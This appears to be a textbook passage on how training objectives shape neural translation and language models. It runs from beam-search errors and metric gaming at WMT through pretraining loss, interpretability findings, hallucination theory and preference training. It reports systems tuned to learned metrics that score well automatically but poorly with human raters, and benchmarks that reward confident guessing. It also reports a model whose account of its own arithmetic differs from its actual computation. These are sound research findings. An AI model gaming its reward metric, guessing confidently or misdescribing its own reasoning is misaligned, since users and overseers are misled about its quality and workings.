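Beam search usually avoids this error because it discards the end marker early. A beam of 10 keeps the end marker after the first step only if it is among the ten most probable first tokens. A wider beam is more likely to keep it, and the marker's probability then stays at 0.001 while those of the longer candidates keep shrinking. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows that BLEU for another English–German transformer was highest with a beam of 10, and that wider beams lowered it by producing translations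 that were too short.

Forbidding empty outputs does not stop exact search from choosing translations that are too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, exact search often chose ones between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source's length. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. The network's probabilities were therefore a reasonable guide among translations of equal length, though this test covered only the 48.3 per cent of sentences for which exact search finished in time.

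A common remedy, length normalisation, divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. The empty output in the example has one token, the end marker, so it scores log 0.001, or −6.9. The 20-word translation has 21 tokens with the end marker, so it scores −7.1 divided by 21, or −0.34, and ranks higher. With this correction, exact search produced translations of about the right length but scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below plain beam search.

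Label smoothing, a common training technique, makes the length problem worse. It lowers the target probability of the correct token from 1 to a value such as 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the vocabulary. A network that would have given a word a probability of 0.7 now gives it about 0.63. The probability of the 20-word translation falls from 0.0008 to 0.0001, while that of the empty output falls only from 0.001 to 0.0009. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, identified this effect and a second cause of empty outputs. Sentences of every length end with the same marker, so the marker is common in training and the network gives it too much probability at the start of a translation. Using different end markers for different lengths removed this second cause.

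### Whether the model or the search is at fault

Stahlberg and Byrne regard the empty outputs as a serious failure of the model, which translates well only when the search makes the right number of mistakes. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) instead blame the practice of searching for the single most probable output. In their experiments, the model's distribution as a whole reproduced various statistics of human translations well, while the output of beam search deviated from them. Because the most probable translations together accounted for so little of the probability, Eikema and Aziz call the top one "essentially arbitrary".

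The most probable output can be a bad translation even when a network has minimised its loss correctly. Suppose that one in 1,000 translations in the training data is blank because of a processing error, and that a network learns this rate perfectly. Suppose also that a source sentence has ten places where two words are equally good. It then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, good translations, which share 99.9 per cent of the probability, so each has a probability just below 0.001. The blank output has a probability of 0.001, which makes it the most probable single output, although an output drawn at random from the network's distribution would be a good translation 999 times in 1,000.

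Real networks also give some probability to poor translations, so a single random draw is risky. Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many translations and picks the one most similar to the others on average. If the sentence in the example has 20 words, two good translations share 15 words on average, while the empty output shares none with either. An approximate version of this method was competitive with the usual search.

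The model is still partly at fault. The smoothing experiments show that training choices raise the relative probability of empty outputs, and Stahlberg and Byrne's larger transformer produced them half as often as the smaller one. The model can also rank good translations in the wrong order. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an English–German example in which the empty output ranked first among the model's top ten and the best translation ranked tenth. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also treats the most probable output as a poor choice, but examines what causes this and whether methods that seek probable outputs can still be useful. The evidence from both sides fits a model that has learned a lot about translation but whose probabilities do not rank outputs by quality.

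### Training on a quality score

Designers can instead train or select translations with a score for quality. For many years the standard score was BLEU, which counts how many of the output's sequences of one, two, three and four words also occur in a human reference translation. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

The factor B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

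If the reference translation is "the train leaves from platform two", the incorrect output "the train leaves from platform ten" gets a BLEU score of 76 out of 100, because it shares 5 of its 6 words, 4 of 5 word pairs, 3 of 4 three-word sequences and 2 of 3 four-word sequences with the reference. The correct paraphrase "platform two is where the train departs" scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. BLEU is more useful over a large test set, but it still rewards similar wording more than correct meaning.

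Minimum-risk training, which Shen and colleagues applied to neural translation in 2016, lowers the average error of the network's own outputs:

R(θ) = Σᵧ p(y | x; θ) Δ(y, y*)

Here y* is the human translation, and Δ is an error score such as 1 minus BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. The full sum is impossible to compute, so training uses a small sample of outputs. Suppose the sample has two outputs, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and errors 0.5 and 0.2. The risk is 0.38, and making the two equally probable would lower it to 0.35. Training shifts probability towards the better output, as the policy gradient does with rewards. Training this way also reduces exposure bias, because the network learns from sentences it has produced. This method reduced hallucinations in Wang and Sennrich's experiments.

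A better score does not guarantee a better translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a system trained first on cross-entropy, then on a mixture of cross-entropy and a reward similar to BLEU. The second stage raised the English–French BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16. On a scale from 0 to 6, human raters gave the system 4.46 before this stage and 4.44 after it, compared with 4.82 for human translations. The gain in BLEU was small, so the raters might have missed a slight improvement.

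### Learned metrics and the errors they reward

Newer metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Some compare the output with a reference, while quality estimation models need only the source and the output. These metrics can recognise good paraphrases that BLEU would score low, and can provide a useful training signal. Direct Quality Optimization, a method described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences. Human evaluation confirmed that it improved translations. The gains extended to languages left out of this training step, as one would expect if a model shares much of its computation between languages.

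Selecting the output with the highest score, however, also selects for errors in the metric. Suppose a system has 26 equally good candidates and the metric's random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will then be about 10 points too high on average. Some errors are systematic, and generating more candidates makes it more likely that one of them will score too high because of such an error.

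Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, ran into both problems when they built substitute reference translations for WMT, an annual conference whose translation contest compares systems from companies and universities. They used seven models to generate up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents, then ranked the candidates with learned metrics. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the top-ranked candidates as being in the wrong language, about 145 of them correctly. Of the 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the metrics had rated fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Subtracting a penalty for the wrong language eliminated the flagged cases and barely lowered the metric's own score.

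The corrected selection still had a weakness that only human ratings revealed. Raters marked errors in each passage and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Where the candidate selected using the metric came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored within about 2 points of six of the strongest systems in the contest. Where it came from a smaller, openly available model, usually one built for translation, it scored 14 to 17 points below them. Gemini's own contest entry scored almost the same on both groups of passages (82.8 and 82.5), so the second group was no harder.

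One of the smaller models, TranslateGemma, had the best average MetricX score of all seven, yet human raters gave the documents selected from it only 54.1 points on average, against 79.0 for those from GPT-5.5. Kanojia and colleagues point out that some systems may have been tuned on the same family of metrics later used to score them. Their own check on the previous year's data had already given them reason to doubt the metrics. When human raters gave two translations of the same passage different scores, each of the three metrics ranked the pair in the same order only 56 to 58 per cent of the time.

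### Human and automatic rankings

The 2025 WMT contest was a large test of how far metrics can mislead. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report results for 60 systems, with human evaluation in 16 language pairs. The organisers had earlier published an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), warning that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their outputs.

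A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its developers trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, using rewards from a learned metric and a language model judge. The automatic ranking also used evaluators from the same families as these two. Human raters often ranked the system lower. The table shows their scores for five pairs in which it led the automatic ranking.

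| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech–German | 87.2 | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 78.5 |

The Egyptian Arabic result is the most extreme. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that quality estimation metrics would probably fail to detect because they usually receive no information about the target language. The system trained on metrics was still the best entry in the contest's category for systems built under restrictions on size and data, and in English–Chinese human raters scored it well above the human translation.

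The overall winner in 2025 was a general language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. In ten of those, annotators judged it at least as good as the human translation. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. This is good evidence that language models had reached the level of ordinary professional work in several languages, but some of the annotators' scores are uncertain. For English–Chinese, the correlation between annotators was only 0.23. A check of the Serbian results found that annotators had missed obviously wrong words and marked correct passages as errors.

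Systems still translated some languages poorly. No system scored more than 10 points for Maasai, and models often wrote Swahili instead. Even the human translation scored only 9.6, so the ratings may be unreliable too.

The organisers of WMT's 2026 contest planned to have people rate every system, except perhaps obviously bad ones, and to no longer use automatic scores to choose which systems people would rate. In Kanojia and colleagues' analysis of the published ratings, translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average score. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked eighth when scores were averaged over passages and second when they were averaged over whole documents. These rankings are approximate because different systems were rated on different passages.

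An automatic evaluator entered in the same year's contest ranked the human work differently. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an average rank of 1.3 for the corrected machine translations but 13.3 for the human translations written from scratch, behind many machine systems. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that the best translations in the human evaluation were mediocre.

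Language models asked to judge translations generally did better than older metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team, compares several methods of judging translations with the 2026 human ratings. Each method is scored on how well it predicts differences in quality between translations of the same passage and on how well it ranks whole translation systems, with 1 being a perfect score on each.

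| Evaluator | Differences between translations | Order of systems |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric (the team's own method, using Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi22 (no reference) | 0.426 | 0.724 |

chrF, a simple overlap score, ranked the systems better than three learned metrics did. The reason may be that developers had optimised their systems for learned metrics and not for chrF, but the comparison does not test this.

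Language-model judges may have their own biases. For its main results, the Hunyuan team averaged the scores of two judges, one of which was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That model was also the translator with the highest average on the general tests, scoring 94.09 points when it reasoned before answering. A different judge, from OpenAI, ranked it fourth and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first. The difference could come from a judge favouring its own style or from the judges applying different standards, and human ratings of the same translations would be needed to tell which.

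## Text generation: what predicting the next token teaches

A general language model trains on the same kind of loss as a translation network, but without a source sentence. Developers gather a very large body of text from web pages, books and computer code, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. They call this stage pretraining to distinguish it from the later stages that produce a chat assistant or a coding agent. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text.

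For a text of T tokens, the loss is the average cross-entropy per token:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Suppose the text is "The Seine flows through Paris." and the network gives its tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Seine | 0.0002 | 8.52 |
| flows | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| through | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Paris | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.4 | 0.92 |

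The average loss is 2.49, about the same as for a network that gives equal probability to 12 tokens at every step. "Seine" has the largest loss because a sentence that starts with "The" can be about almost anything. "Paris" has the smallest, but only if the network has learned some geography. If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the average would rise to 3.22.

### What lowers the loss

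Learning grammar lowers the loss because words often depend on others some distance away. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. When the model predicts the word after "completely out of", those two words don't include the earlier "she" or "he" that determines whether the phrase should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If both versions are equally common, the model does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 on that word. A network that can use the earlier pronoun can bring this loss close to zero.

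Predicting some tokens requires a calculation. In "the train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at 10:15", the last number follows from the first two, and a network that can add times will predict it better than one that has only learned which numbers are common. The incentive to learn this is weak, though. If one token in 10,000 depends on such a sum, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by only 0.00045.

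The loss depends on what people wrote, whether or not it was true. Suppose 70 per cent of the sentences on some subject repeat a popular mistake and 30 per cent correct it. If nothing in the preceding text shows which kind of sentence is coming, the loss is lowest when the network gives the mistake a probability of 0.7. If the mistake is more common on some kinds of web page, the network can lower its loss by recognising those pages. It may then represent which sources are reliable, but it will still predict the mistake on unreliable pages.

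Next-token training doesn't favour helpful text over typical text either. On a web forum, the message after a question about a broken boiler is often a joke, or a complaint from someone with the same boiler. A pretrained model that continues the question in this way has predicted well, even if the person who typed it wanted an answer. Developers deal with this later by training on people's preferences. As in image classification, the loss also doesn't measure how harmful an error is, so a wrong digit in a drug dose can raise the loss no more than an unexpected synonym does.

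### Repetition, rhyme and sums

One of the best-understood mechanisms that language models learn lets them continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story contains "Ada Brisk", an invented name that wasn't in the training data. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Brisk" carries the information that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Ada". It attends to "Brisk" and raises the probability that "Brisk" comes next. The mechanism requires no knowledge of names and also works on repeated sequences of random tokens.

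*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, investigated how much induction heads matter. The researchers compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, to see how much a model gains from what it has already read. Early in training, this gain jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. Models with a single layer, which cannot carry out the two steps, showed no jump. When the researchers altered the attention so that one layer was enough, the jump appeared. In small models, removing the induction heads also removed most of the gain. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, so other mechanisms that form at the same time may contribute.

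Rhyme is harder than repetition, because the last word of a line limits which words can come before it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme.

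When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. Inserting a word this way worked in about 70 per cent of cases across 25 poems. These interventions are much stronger evidence of planning than the active features alone, because they changed earlier words in the line as well as the last one. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

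For the sum 36 + 59, the same study found two parallel routes. One estimates that the answer is around 92. The other works like a table for the last digit, in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Working out the last digit is addition modulo 10, which is related to the task that small transformers solve by rotation. The last-digit features were also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, for instance where the next token was the year a journal published a certain volume.

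When asked how it had found the answer, the model produced a different account, in which it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Predicting sums in the training text favours any internal calculation that gives the right digits, while predicting explanations favours the method people describe, which is usually the one taught at school. The loss does not require the calculation and the explanation to match, so a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer.

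Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They studied a simplified copy of the model, which may differ from the original in important ways.

### Whether single neurons are readable

Researchers turned to such copies because the neurons, or units, of the feed-forward layers seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated patterns. Researchers used sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries also applied to ESMFold, to try to separate these patterns.

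*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its main evidence. Cammarata had co-written the study of InceptionV1 in which information about cars seemed to spread over several dog units. According to the new essay, no later unit reads that combination, so the network was not using it to store cars. In a summary of press coverage, *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape common to the two. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version.

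For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures result from gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

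The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far down the researcher looks among weak activations, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated jobs.

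In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on inputs that look unrelated but has the same effect each time, adding "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not show that each neuron has only one job, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

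Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons selected by an AI agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

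Understanding each neuron in a model may not be enough to understand the whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect description of every one of those neurons, a researcher would still need a way to summarise what hundreds of thousands of them do together. The same study found that Tigges and colleagues had left out a block that processes every token. Including it raised the share of active neurons the model needed to stay within the limit to 12 per cent, from the 7.8 per cent implied by the original figure.

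Other researchers have attacked or narrowed the claim. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor*. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks superposition occurs in the vectors that carry information between layers, where the need for compression is greater, rather than in MLP neurons. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A neuron's output is also a fixed vector at varying strength, so its meaning could change with strength too. However, Hewitt's vector came from a deliberate search, and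 the meanings of naturally occurring vectors may be more stable.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports the case for neurons. It found that neurons break a model's computation into as few parts as sparse autoencoders do. There is good evidence that neurons are much more readable than researchers believed in 2023. Cammarata's estimate of 90 per cent still needs a test by people outside Cammarata's company; inneratom-ai has announced one but not yet published it.

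### Why rare facts lead to confident falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and argue that pretraining would produce them even if all the training data were true.

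Their proof starts from an easier task, which is to recognise whether an answer is valid. Imagine a collection in which half the answers are valid ones from the training data and half are random errors. A language model can sort them if we count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

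rate of false output ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Each birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. A model that sorts 10 per cent of the collection wrongly must therefore produce falsehoods at a rate of at least 19 per cent minus δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own output falls above the cut-off and how often real text does. Training with cross-entropy keeps δ small, because δ equals the slope of the loss when all the probabilities above the cut-off are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss.

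Pretrained models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns they can learn. Birthdays have no pattern, so even a network that has read a million of them can only guess one it didn't see in training. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how common such unseen facts are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a sample concern someone whose birthday appears only once, then about 20 per cent of new statements will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the sample. A calibrated model makes statements about such people as often as real text does, and nearly all the dates it gives for them are wrong.

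Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of falsehoods is at least this share, minus corrections that shrink as the data grow. With a share of 20 per cent, 100 million training facts and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 per cent. With 100,000 facts, the corrections are so large that the theorem guarantees no minimum. The theorem also implies little about Einstein's birthday, which appears in so many texts that large models seldom get it wrong.

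Language models also make false statements that don't involve rare facts. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

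### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who choose the version of a model with the best scores will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

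The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0, then an answer with probability p of being right is worth, on average,

p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the threshold is 75 per cent. An answer that is 80 per cent likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and one that is 70 per cent likely is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Turned round, a threshold of t needs a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 for 50 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. (The paper misprints the penalty for 75 per cent as 2.)

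OpenAI's announcement of the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column adds what each would score out of 100 with a penalty of 3:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, both models score lower than a model that always declines to answer. The models were not told of any penalty, and might have answered fewer questions if they had been, so Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions. They also want it included in the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for hallucinations would have little influence by comparison.

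### How far the argument reaches

One criticism, made in *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the source of the training text. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a true one. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by letting the analyst define which statements are errors, but it still treats facts as independent of one another and assumes that each question has one correct answer. Many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a person's nationality can sometimes be guessed from their surname, and their age from their graduation date. The theorem for facts that appear once is therefore most convincing for dates, titles and numbers.

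The calibration term limits the argument further. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were visibly less calibrated after reinforcement learning, and when δ is large, the argument no longer guarantees a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models, since a program with a database and a calculator that otherwise says "I don't know" would never produce one. Their explanation for finished assistants therefore depends mostly on the claim about incentives, which is less well tested. Counting the tests that reward guessing does not show how much of the guessing they cause.

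Miao and Kearns tested the statistical part of the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using simple word-sequence models and language models that learned from examples in their prompts. The models hallucinated more when a larger share of facts appeared only once, as the theory predicts. Giving some training examples extra weight made the models less calibrated and reduced hallucinations. These results support the trade-off between calibration and avoiding falsehoods, but the experiments were much simpler than pretraining a large model.

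Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that leads it to decline questions. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model declined to answer. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, it replied that Batkin plays chess. So later training can teach a model to abstain, but this mechanism depends on whether a name is familiar, which is only a proxy for being able to answer. The model may guess when a name is well known but the requested fact is not.

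### Whether one token at a time limits planning

Some researchers trace other failures to the objective itself. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan constructed a task that standard training fails to teach. The prompt describes a star-shaped map, with several arms leading out from a centre, and names a goal at the end of one arm. The answer is the list of points from the centre to the goal. Only the first step, choosing the right arm, is difficult, because each later point is the next one along.

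During training, the network predicts each point after seeing the correct earlier ones. It soon learns to look up the neighbour of the last point, a shortcut that brings the loss on the later points to nearly zero. The network then has to learn the first step from a single token, without help from the rest of the path. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, the networks never learned it, although their architecture could represent a solution. They chose an arm at random, so with five arms they would be right 20 per cent of the time. Networks that wrote the path backwards from the goal solved the task easily, since every step is then a lookup.

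However, the probability of any text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a network that predicted perfectly would reproduce planned text as well as any other kind. Kalai and colleagues remark that producing one word at a time limits a model no more than it limits a human speaker. Training can also reward a network for preparing for later tokens. Later positions attend to the representations at earlier ones, so backpropagation carries the error on a rhyme back to the computation at the preceding line break. The "rabbit" feature could have arisen this way.

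It could also be a by-product, if whatever helps to predict the next word also happens to help with later ones. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tried to separate the two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). On an artificial task, their transformer clearly computed information in advance, even though this made its current prediction somewhat worse. In small language models, the by-product explanation fitted better, though computing in advance became more common as models grew. Next-token training can therefore produce planning, but the star map shows that it can also fail to do so when an easier pattern accounts for most of the loss.

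One alternative is to predict several tokens at once. From each position, the network predicts the next n tokens with separate output layers:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σₖ log p(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ), for k from 1 to n

On the star map, a network cannot rely on looking up a neighbour if it has to name the second point before it has seen the first. Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta tested this objective in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). Their model with 13 billion parameters solved 12 per cent more problems on one programming test and 17 per cent more on another than a comparable next-token model. The benefit grew with the size of the model. But better scores on short programs are only indirect evidence of better planning, because the extra predictions may have provided a richer training signal.

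Text diffusion hides a random share of the tokens and trains the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. To write, the system starts with every position hidden and reveals the tokens over a number of steps. It doesn't have to work from left to right, so it can choose the end of a line before the beginning. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this type that performed about as well as Llama 3 of the same size.

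The order of prediction also matters for facts. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) showed that a left-to-right model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot supply A when asked about B. LLaDA, which learns to predict in both directions, did better than the much stronger GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem.

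## Chat assistants: training on what people prefer

To turn a pretrained language model into a chat assistant, developers need an objective that favours helpful answers over typical ones. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can often read two answers and say which is better. So developers collect many such comparisons, train a second network to predict them, and use its output as a reward.

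*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that human judgements could be used to train simulated robots and systems that play Atari games. People compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, covering less than 1 per cent of what the system did in training. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours for which nobody had written a reward.

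### From comparisons to a reward

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt in a new set. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons and is much faster than judging each pair separately. Two contractors who saw the same pair agreed on which answer was better about 73 per cent of the time.

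The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two of these numbers into a predicted preference:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is softmax with two classes. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted probability that the contractor prefers A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is 1 higher than B's and to 88 per cent if it is 2 higher. Training minimises the cross-entropy on the contractors' choices. If A's reward is 1 higher, the loss is 0.31 when the contractor chose A and 1.31 when they chose B.

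The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. A difference of 1 can describe either a group in which everyone slightly favours A or a group in which 73 per cent always choose A and the rest always choose B. A designer might want to treat these two groups differently, but the formula does not distinguish them.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted which of two responses a contractor would prefer with 72.4 per cent accuracy for contractors whose comparisons they had trained on, and 69.6 per cent for other contractors. This is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, but the models still gave the higher reward to the less preferred response in more than a quarter of pairs.

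### Reward minus a penalty

In the last stage, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, and a policy-gradient method makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared, so the objective includes a penalty for departing from the original model, meaning the one at the start of this stage:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[log(p(y | x; θ) / p₀(y | x))]

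Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

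Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives an answer with reward 0 90 per cent of the time and an answer with reward 1 the other 10 per cent. The formula multiplies the second answer's probability by exp(1/β) and then rescales both.

| Penalty strength β | exp(1/β) | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55% | 45% |
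| 0.25 | 54.6 | 14% | 86% |

At a penalty strength of 0.25, always giving the second answer would raise the average reward from 0.86 to 1. But the penalty would rise from 0.40 to 0.58, so the objective would fall from 0.46 to 0.42. An answer that has zero probability under the original model stays at zero, however high its reward.

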